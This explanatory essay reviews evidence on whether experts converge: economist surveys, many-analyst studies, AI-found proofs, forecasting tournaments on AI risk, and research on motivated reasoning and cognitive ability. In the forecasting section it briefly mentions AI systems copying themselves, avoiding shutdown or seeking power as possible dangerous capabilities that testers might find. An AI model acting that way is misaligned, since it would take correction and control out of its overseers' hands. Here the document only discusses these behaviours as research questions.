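Leading economists are close to unanimous on some policy questions and divided on others. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business regularly asks a standing panel of them whether they agree with statements about policy. In 2012, nobody on the panel agreed that a return to the gold standard would give the average American better employment and more stable prices. About 2% agreed that rent control had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing in cities that used it, while about 80% disagreed. But in 2013, about a third agreed and about a third disagreed that a federal minimum wage of $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

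In *Views among Economists* (2013), Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl found that a panel of leading economists agreed most on questions with a large research literature and did not split into political camps. The optimistic thesis predicts this if the literature contains good evidence. But economists may also agree because they defer to the same authorities. In *Who said or what said?* (2023), an experiment with 2,425 economists in 19 countries, Javdani and Chang found clear evidence of ideological bias and bias towards authority. The panel's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges would be.

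### Many teams, one data set

Experts often explain a disagreement by saying that the other side relies on different data. Researchers can test this by giving many teams the same data and question.

For *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for darker-skinned players. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players, and the other nine found no significant relationship.

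The teams used 21 combinations of control variables, the other facts about players and matches that an analyst tries to hold constant. The differences in their results weren't readily explained by the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, or other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work. If skill made analysts converge in this study, the effect was too small to see easily.

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger study on a more political question, whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. No two teams made the same set of major decisions or got the same set of numbers. The researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation.

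Part of the spread may come from how broad the question was. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses. They could choose between different measures of immigration and six measures of support for social policy, on matters as different as pensions and housing. Immigration could affect support for one and not the other, so two teams with different results might both be right. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. That is a fair defence of the design, but Engzell's point still means the spread overstates how much the teams disagreed about any one fact. On the other hand, every team began by reproducing an earlier study that had found no effect, which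 may have pulled their estimates closer together.

Researchers have since used the same data to argue about whether political views affect results. Before starting, team members had said whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) analysed 1,253 statistical models from 71 of the teams. They found similar simple averages for teams with different politics, but after they controlled for the teams' disciplines and other characteristics, pro-immigration teams reported significantly more positive effects than anti-immigration teams. Five research design choices accounted for about two thirds of this gap.

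Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reply in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that the result depends on a coding error that effectively excluded four teams whose results contradicted it, and that the effect was no longer statistically significant when they corrected the error. A blog post about their comment, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, adds that they tried 84 models and found the effect only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau deny making a coding error and stand by their conclusions in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026).

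The evidence for an ideological effect looks weak because the effect appears under so few specifications. Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, ideology explains little of the spread. Their main regressions included the teams' politics, statistical skill, experience with the topic, size and disciplines, which together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the estimates.

Many of the conflicting answers may come from defensible choices. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), which gave the immigration question to AI agents, found thousands of analyses that had no major methodological errors but reached opposite conclusions. A more skilled analyst would avoid the bad analyses but would still have to choose among the good ones. Two such analysts might agree if they ran each other's analyses and reported the whole range of results, but they would then be agreeing that the data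 can't settle the question.

### Mathematicians on proofs made by AI

A mathematical proof needs no such choice, because other people can check every step. In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's AI model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. Longer proofs take more work to check, but a computer can do it. When OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, the company also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Mathematicians who had expected the opposite result, however confidently, had nothing left to dispute.

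They still disagree about the value of such results. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. In their view, a solution is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want.

Experts also disagree about who should get credit as an author. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. But Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs papers as a company.

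Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether the companies' approach will leave people with a poorer understanding of mathematics. More evidence could help resolve that, but not a difference in final values. A mathematician who wants understanding for its own sake and one who mainly wants to know which theorems are true could still disagree about how much a proof that nobody understands is worth.

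### Surveys ask about open questions

All of these surveys overstate how much experts disagree overall, because nobody surveys a profession about what it has already settled. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025), the source of the 2024 conference figures, was designed to cover some of the most contentious issues in physics. Respondents to the later survey were told that the big bang was well established, and then asked what the phrase "big bang" implies. Even so, this was the only one of that survey's ten questions on which more than two thirds chose the same answer, with 68% saying that the phrase refers to the universe evolving from a hot, dense state and leaves open whether time had a beginning.

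Suppose that physicists all agree on 95 of every 100 questions in their field, and that on each of the other five, two physicists picked at random have a 20% chance of agreeing. A survey of only those five questions would make the field look deeply divided, but on a question picked at random from all 100, the two would have a 96% chance of agreeing. Nobody knows the real proportions, which would depend on what counts as one question.

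This problem may be worse for philosophy. Bertrand Russell argued in 1912 that once definite knowledge about a subject becomes possible, people stop calling it philosophy and treat it as a separate science. If so, philosophers could help settle many questions and still be left with mostly unsettled ones. Comparing philosophy's present questions with all of physics would then be unfair, although philosophers still have not converged on the questions they have left.

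Survey respondents also select themselves. Fewer than one in ten of the researchers Nature e-mailed took part, and those with strong opinions about the meaning of quantum mechanics were probably more likely to do so. CERN Courier suggests that the survey may have missed many working physicists who just do the calculations and take no interest in interpretation. These physicists neither agree nor disagree with each other about what the wavefunction is.

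## Do experts converge when they argue at length or when events intervene?

A survey doesn't show whether experts' views change after they hear each other out. To measure that, researchers have to bring together people who disagree, give them plenty of time to argue, and ask for their views before and after. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with the question of whether AI will destroy humanity.

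In 2022, the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts. The two groups disagreed widely about the main threats to humanity, so the institute set up this smaller project on AI to find out why.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI joined an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The 11 concerned participants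 were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

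The arguments may have caused little of even this small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute had also chosen people with extreme views, who tend to give slightly less extreme answers when asked again, even if no one has argued with them.

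Such a lasting disagreement counts against the optimistic thesis. The institute tested four explanations for it.

### Why did they still disagree?

The institute found moderate evidence that the two groups had listened to each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well during the project and in later surveys.

Perhaps they expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events by 2030 should bring them closer together. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger dispute. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce this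 by about 5%, to 21.48 points.

A made-up example shows why it's hard for a single question to do much better.

| | Forecast now | If testers find dangerous abilities | If they find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 24 | 29.5 | 14.5 |

If the concerned participant thinks there is a 50% chance that testers will find dangerous abilities, and the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance, the concerned participant expects an average gap of 22 points after the tests and the sceptic expects 16. If they agreed on the chance, neither would expect the gap to shrink, because neither could predict which way the other's forecast would move on average. So the two sides can expect a crux to narrow their dispute only if they disagree about how it will turn out. The institute's best crux had a small effect, which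 suggests that the disagreement about 2100 does not come mainly from disagreement about what will happen by 2030.

The answers to some questions would have changed one group's views but not the other's. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, a common topic in public arguments about AI, did not seem to be a strong crux for either group.

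Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because a change of mind among people they trust would mean that surprising new information had emerged. But people may also defer to their peers, in which case each group could become more united without learning anything about AI.

The groups' long-term expectations explain more of the gap. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group.

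The institute then asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of these at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The concerned group's odds were about 1.6 times the sceptics', compared with about 200 times for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about when things will go wrong and how badly. The institute changed both the period and the range of outcomes at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the closer agreement.

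The last explanation is a difference in worldview. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group also gave more weight to many-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. These look like different priors, which discussion need not remove. Some participants may also have overweighted their own judgement, as people do in laboratory experiments.

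The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the project can't show how often able people converge. It also can't separate the effects of expertise, forecasting experience and social circle, since nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were experts from overlapping networks. It had no comparison group of less able people, so greater ability may have helped a little or not at all. The institute suggests that smaller groups, more time and meeting in person might work better.

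### Does a better record settle the matter?

If one side had a better forecasting record, the other might have reason to defer to it. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published the first accuracy results from the 2022 tournament. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

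These results give both groups a reason to expect faster progress. They are weak evidence about which group is right about catastrophe, because the two sides in the 2023 project already agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. Most of that project's questions will have answers in 2030, but the institute leaves open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be right.

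In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy was only weakly related to views about AI among members of the public with known forecasting records, with rank correlations between −0.2 and 0.27. Less accurate forecasters tended to expect faster progress in drug discovery and self-driving cars, while more accurate ones tended to expect more investment in AI.

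### Disagreement and uncertainty

The panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, known as LEAP, is a roughly monthly survey of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. On many of them, people give a range as well as a best guess, which lets researchers separate two reasons why the panel's forecasts are spread out. One is that each person is unsure, and the other is that people disagree. If everyone has equal weight, then

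total variance = average variance of each person's own forecast + variance of their average forecasts

Suppose two people forecast the share of US work hours in which workers will use generative AI in 2030. One expects 10% and the other 26%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, or a variance of 8² = 64. Both forecasts are 8 points from their average of 18%, so disagreement adds another 64. Half of the total variance therefore comes from disagreement and half from the forecasters' own uncertainty.

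Murphy and colleagues found a similar result across the panel's first three surveys. Individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance in the experts' forecasts, and disagreement between experts for 51%. Even if every expert had the same average forecast, about half of the variance would remain. Differences between types of expert were small and rarely statistically significant, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same field.

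Murphy and colleagues misstated one of the panel's best-known results when they first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. They had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose it would answer 23%, while believing there was almost no chance that most of the panel would. After critics raised this in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed the wording there and in the report.

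### What do economists disagree about?

Experts who disagree about AI's economic effects might expect AI to improve at different speeds, or they might expect the same AI to have different effects. In 2025, Tom Cunningham concluded that they mainly disagreed about the speed. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, concluded that they mainly disagreed about the effects. They asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what would happen to the economy in each case. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

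A simplified example shows how the two kinds of disagreement differ. Suppose two economists, Ann and Ben, each forecast annual growth with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

| | Ann's forecast | Ben's forecast | Share of total variance that comes from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree only about speed. Both expect growth of 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.5% without it, but Ann gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Ben gives it 30%. | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
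| They disagree only about effects. Both give rapid progress a 20% chance, but Ann expects growth of 2.5% with it and 2% without it, while Ben expects 5% and 3%. | 2.1% | 3.4% | 16% |

The real figures were similar. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI made up 16.1% of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, and disagreement about the speed of progress made up 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was individual uncertainty. For forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, the figures were 39.7% for effects and 0.2% for speed.

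The main finding is about disagreement among economists. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median AI expert expected growth of 5.3% in 2050 and the median economist 3.5%, but Karger and colleagues found that differences between groups were small compared with those within them.

The result also depends on the economists' belief that even rapid progress would have fairly modest effects. If Ann and Ben both thought rapid progress would raise growth to 20% a year, their disagreement about speed alone would put their forecasts at 4.25% and 7.75%. Speed could therefore be the main crux among people who expect AI to transform the economy, even if it hardly matters among those who don't. Some of the apparent disagreement about effects may be about AI itself, because two economists could imagine different abilities from the same description of rapid progress. Karger and colleagues think this had a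 limited effect, since the economists' written explanations suggested that they mostly understood the scenarios the same way.

If the decomposition is right, news of more capable AI may do little to bring economists together. Some evidence supports this. LEAP respondents in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than the participants in Karger and colleagues' survey did, but their economic forecasts were much the same. Data on what capable AI does to growth and jobs would be more likely to settle the dispute.

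### How a proof can end a dispute

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute set a $1 million prize for each of these seven mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

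Some of this disagreement came from different information. Many people with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. People with low forecasts generally didn't mention his statement or dismissed it. They often argued that current kinds of AI could not make the necessary conceptual breakthroughs, and several thought it would take an entirely new design.

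A year later, AI had made two such breakthroughs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal model's proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down. The company had tried the model on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, and *The Pioneer* quoted OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

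The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the problems at once.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. Dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked it, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the proof was correct.

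No one can now reasonably deny that AI of this kind can help solve such a problem, but LEAP's question is still open because its terms are stricter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The solution must first appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also judge that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

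The two-year rule prevents the Clay Institute from recognising either proof in 2027, but it could still recognise both by 2030. It took seven years after publication to recognise the one earlier solution, and a similar delay would push recognition past 2030. Someone who gave a low forecast for 2027 because of the rule was right, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

Two experts could therefore have given the same 10% forecast for different reasons, one doubting AI's ability and the other expecting the Clay Institute to be slow. The proofs refute only the first expert's reason. An event that ends one disagreement can also reveal another between experts who had given the same forecast.

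### How the panel has changed its mind

Less dramatic events have also changed the panel's forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI would affect society by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

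| | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Experts also agreed more with each other, as the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Nobody had organised a debate between the experts and superforecasters, so the most likely cause of their convergence is that both groups had watched AI improve. Some may also have moved towards the panel's published results, which would be homogenisation.

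The dispute about existential catastrophe is much harder for events to settle. A catastrophe would prove the sceptics wrong, but it might leave no survivors to change their minds. The sceptics' final forecast implied a 99.88% chance of reaching 2100 without one, and the concerned group's implied an 80% chance. Reaching 2100 safely would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the sceptics' forecast by only about 1.25. Someone who had considered the two forecasts equally credible would then be only 56% confident in the sceptics'.

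## Do people of higher cognitive ability hold more similar views?

The people who spent eight weeks arguing about AI were nearly all highly able, so we can't tell from their disagreement whether less able people would have disagreed more. Psychologists have asked people across a much wider range of ability about politics, science, religion and morality, but few of these studies report how much answers vary at each level of ability. Most report how the average answer changes with ability, or how far apart the averages of two political groups are.

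### A table about guns

The best-known result suggests that ability drives people apart. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of *numeracy*, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person then interpreted one small table. Some saw the results of a fictional trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
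|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Most people make one of two quick comparisons. Among people who used the cream, about three times as many got better as got worse. More users than non-users also got better. Both comparisons suggest that the cream works, but far more people used it than didn't, so the right comparison is between the proportions who got better in each group. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), who reused these numbers in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, report that users did worse, with 74.8% getting better compared with 83.6% of non-users.

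For some subjects, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings, so that the correct answer was that the cream worked. For others, they kept the numbers but relabeled the table to show how many cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns had an increase or decrease in crime. Across all versions, 59% of subjects chose the wrong answer.

When the table was about skin cream, people's politics made no meaningful difference to how well they read it. Numeracy helped, mostly at the top of the scale. Among people in the top half for numeracy, 48% read the table correctly, compared with 75% in the top tenth. When the table was about guns, people did better if the correct answer suited their politics, and this advantage was larger among more numerate people. It was 45 percentage points for people who got seven numeracy questions right and 25 points for those who got three right.

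Kahan and colleagues think people protect their standing in groups they care about. One citizen's mistake about gun control changes no policy, but a citizen who disagrees with friends about it can lose their trust. So people make the quick comparison and stop if they like the answer. If they don't, they look harder, but only the numerate are skilled enough to find the correct answer.

The estimate behind this theory is imprecise. The 20-point difference between the two groups has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be as small as 4. Only about a tenth of the subjects scored seven or more, and about half of those saw a table about guns, so the estimate relies on roughly 55 high scorers.

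### Party gaps and the spread of views

The gap between parties can widen without people disagreeing more overall. Suppose that 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans think a gun ban reduces crime among less numerate people, and that the figures are 80% and 20% among more numerate people. If the parties are the same size at both levels of numeracy, half the people at each level think a ban reduces crime, so two people picked at random from the same level have a 50% chance of agreeing.

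| Chance that two people agree | Less numerate | More numerate |
|---|---|---|
| Same party | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Different parties | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Any two people | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In this example, numerate people disagree exactly as often as others do, but their disagreements follow party lines more closely. Kahan and colleagues' experiment therefore tests whether ability makes political opponents agree, but not directly whether it reduces the spread of views. On questions with a scale of answers, a wider party gap increases the overall spread unless each party also becomes more uniform.

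On the skin-cream problem, most low scorers chose the same wrong answer, so they agreed with each other more often than not. In the top half, where 48% were right, two people shown the same table had about a 50% chance of agreeing. In the top tenth, the chance was about 63%. Agreement fell and then rose as ability increased, as expected when a group corrects a shared error.

### Does the result replicate?

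By 2020, Connor and colleagues knew of four attempts to repeat the finding and considered all of them successful. One was by Kahan and Ellen Peters themselves, with 1,596 people. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) listed one success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results.

Part of the discrepancy arises because researchers disagree about what counts as a successful replication. Kahan and colleagues claimed that people read data better when the correct answer suits their politics, and that this bias is stronger among more numerate people. Connor and colleagues tested 746 people, mostly British, with a table about immigration policy. They found the bias but no extra polarisation among more numerate people, and said they had reproduced the effect. Stagnaro and colleagues counted the same study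 as a failed replication. Ballarini and Sloman also found the bias without the numeracy effect in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017). A guest post published by the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication.

Kahan and Peters argued that failed replications may have relied on small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the American population, which one of the original researchers confirmed was suitable. They registered their predictions in advance. Each person saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, with the same numbers as in the original experiment.

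People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped about equally whether the answer suited them (coefficient 0.111) or not (0.110). On gun control, the original topic, the bias was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Other recent studies also find little sign that people of higher cognitive ability are more biased. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), 1,114 Democrats and Republicans interpreted data about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and the two parties did about equally well. *Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) asked 504 people in the UK to rate news messages and found that any link between political bias and cognitive reflection, the tendency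 to check an intuitive answer, was probably small. If anything, more reflective people were probably less biased on political topics.

The main evidence on the other side is a meta-analysis, *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 Americans who had tried to tell true headlines from false ones. It separated people's ability to tell the difference from their general tendency to call headlines true. Analytical thinking, measured with the Cognitive Reflection Test, improved the ability to tell the difference by 0.66 on a scale where the average was 1.19. People also tended to believe headlines that suited their party (coefficient 0.29), and this tendency was stronger among analytical thinkers (interaction 0.16).

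Sultan and colleagues found that better reasoners judged headlines much more accurately but were also somewhat more partisan. They recommend caution about the second finding because the effect is small and they can't explain why large, representative studies have failed to find it. Background beliefs also influence judgments of headlines more than they should influence the reading of a table, because people have to decide whether to trust a headline. Taken together, the studies provide strong evidence of political bias but only weak evidence that ability increases it. They also give little support to the optimistic thesis, because in most of them ability doesn't clearly reduce the bias.

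### Science knowledge and polarisation

In a 2017 study, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff used a nationally representative American survey to compare people's views on six scientific issues with their education, the science classes they had taken and how many general science facts they knew. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, people with more education and science knowledge were further apart along political or religious lines on stem cell research, the big bang, human evolution and climate change. There was little sign of this on genetically modified food and nanotechnology.

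*The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* calls the pattern a funnel, because the gap between liberals and conservatives widens as education increases. This is again a gap between group averages. It could arise without biased reasoning, because people must know their side's position to adopt it, and educated people are more likely to know it.

Results depend heavily on the choice of topics. In *Science Beliefs, Political Ideology, and Cognitive Sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2023) asked two American samples, of 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 topics that an earlier group had considered politically divisive. Partisans disagreed surprisingly little on most of them. People who reasoned better generally held views closer to mainstream science, whatever their politics, and basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of such views.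 The main analysis included the nearly half of the larger sample who failed an attention check, which may have made real relationships look weaker.

In two further experiments on climate change, the topic with the strongest party differences, some people were told to evaluate arguments in a partisan way. Even then, better reasoners were, if anything, less polarised.

Kahan's theory is compatible with much of this. He and his colleagues thought that very few facts become symbols of group loyalty. Americans aren't politically divided over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. On such questions, Kahan and his colleagues expected able people to use their ability to get closer to the truth. The remaining dispute is about the exceptions, which include some of the questions people argue about most.

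### Why able people still favour their own side

*Myside bias* is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of what one already thinks or the groups one belongs to. In a 2007 study of more than 1,400 university students, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West measured this bias by comparing how different groups judged factual claims that some students might find unwelcome. For example, they compared smokers' and non-smokers' opinions of a claim about the dangers of second-hand smoke. In eight such comparisons, they found very little evidence that the gap between groups was smaller among students of higher ability.

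In a 2008 experiment on this bias, American students read that a certain car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. When the car was German, about 78% thought the United States should ban it. When it was an American Ford, about 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher test scores were about as biased as the rest.

Stanovich's explanation is that intelligence tests measure how well people reason when told to reason well. Each student saw only one version of the question about cars, so nothing prompted them to wonder how they would have answered the other. More intelligent people can set aside their own opinions when asked to, but they are no more likely than others to do so unprompted.

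The bias also depends more on the belief than on the person. Someone may be very one-sided about abortion and fair-minded about taxes, so there may be no general habit of bias for intelligence to correct. Even thinking styles that sound relevant make little difference. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* describes a study by Macpherson and Stanovich in which people who scored high on open-mindedness or enjoyed thinking were no more even-handed in the number of arguments they produced for and against their own views.

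### Bias or different priors?

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand object that experiments like Kahan's don't separate political loyalty from prior beliefs. Democrats and Republicans disagree about what gun laws do, and a reasonable person's prior beliefs affect how they treat new evidence even if they have no wish to please their party.

Suppose Carol thinks there is an 80% chance that a table about gun bans will show that they reduce crime. Her first reading of such a table is right 80% of the time. If she reads it as showing that crime fell, then by Bayes' rule she should be 94% sure of her reading, and she can reasonably stop. If she reads it as showing that crime rose, she should be only 50% sure, so she has good reason to check. She therefore checks surprising answers more carefully than expected ones, even though she doesn't care which answer is right.

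Kahan and colleagues chose numbers that made the quick answer wrong every time, so Carol catches her mistake only when that answer surprises her. A less numerate person with the same prior might check just as often but fail to find the mistake. Different priors could therefore produce the same pattern that Kahan and colleagues attribute to loyalty, including the larger gap among numerate people.

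In three studies published in 2021, Tappin and colleagues accounted for people's prior beliefs about the issue. Political identity still affected how people judged evidence, but higher ability no longer increased that effect. They found fairly consistent evidence that people of higher ability relied more on their prior beliefs. *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) reaches the same conclusion, and adds that doubting a source that contradicts much of what you know can be entirely rational. In Stagnaro and colleagues' larger sample, however, ability didn't increase the effect of prior beliefs either.

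The objection shows that polarisation among able people is poor evidence that they reason badly, but they still disagree. If they are good Bayesians with different priors, the optimistic thesis fails for the reason the mathematics of divergent evidence would suggest. The objection also doesn't explain where the priors came from. Someone whose party taught them to expect gun bans to fail may reason faultlessly from a belief they acquired out of loyalty.

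### Moving towards expert opinion

On many questions, people of higher cognitive ability think more like specialists. In a 2010 paper in the journal *Intelligence*, the economists Bryan Caplan and Stephen Miller used the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, to study who shares economists' views on matters such as trade and markets. They measured intelligence with a ten-word vocabulary test. Education had previously seemed to be the strongest predictor of these views, but its estimated effect fell sharply when Caplan and Miller took test scores into account, and intelligence became the best predictor.

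This is some evidence for the optimistic thesis, since economists have studied these questions for longer than most people. But vocabulary depends partly on schooling, so the test can't fully separate intelligence from education. People also learn words from reading and conversation, and may pick up economists' opinions the same way. The study concerns average views, so high scorers could be closer to economists on average and still disagree with each other more than low scorers do.

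Sultan and colleagues' headlines allow a cleaner test because researchers knew which ones were true. Formal education had no clear effect on people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones after controlling for analytical thinking and other characteristics. At least for this task, reasoning well seems to matter more than formal education.

### Religion, politics and morality

In large meta-analyses, people of higher cognitive ability are, on average, a little less religious and less socially conservative. The table gives the average correlations from three of them: Miron Zuckerman and colleagues (2020) on religiosity, Emma Onraet and colleagues (2015) on right-wing social attitudes, and Alexander Jedinger and Axel Burger (2022) on economic attitudes. The right-wing attitudes include authoritarianism and ethnocentrism as well as conservatism.

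| Attitude | Studies | Correlation with cognitive ability | Typical difference between two equally able people, compared with any two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 83 | −0.20 to −0.23 | 97–98% |
| Right-wing social attitudes | 67 | −0.20 | 98% |
| Conservative economic attitudes | 20 | 0.07 | More than 99% |

The last column is calculated from the correlations. If a correlation is r, ability accounts for r² of the variance in people's views, and the standard deviation among people of the same ability is √(1 − r²) times that of the whole population. For r = −0.20, this ratio is about 0.98, so two people with the same test score differ about religion or politics almost as much as two people picked at random.

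This calculation assumes that views are equally spread out at every level of ability, which is what a test of convergence would need to check. The correlations are compatible with high scorers being more alike than low scorers, less alike or equally alike.

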